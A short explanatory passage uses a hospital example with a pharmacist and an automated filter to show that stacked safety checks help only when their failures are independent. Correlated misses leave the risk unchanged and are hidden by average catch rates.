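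Suppose instead that a pharmacist was already checking every answer and catching 95% of the dangerous ones, so that 5 in a million reached patients. If the hospital trusts the filter and drops the pharmacist's check, that number doubles to 10. If it keeps both, and they make their mistakes independently, the number falls to 0.5. But if the filter also misses everything the pharmacist misses, the number stays at 5, and the hospital can't learn this from their average catch rates.
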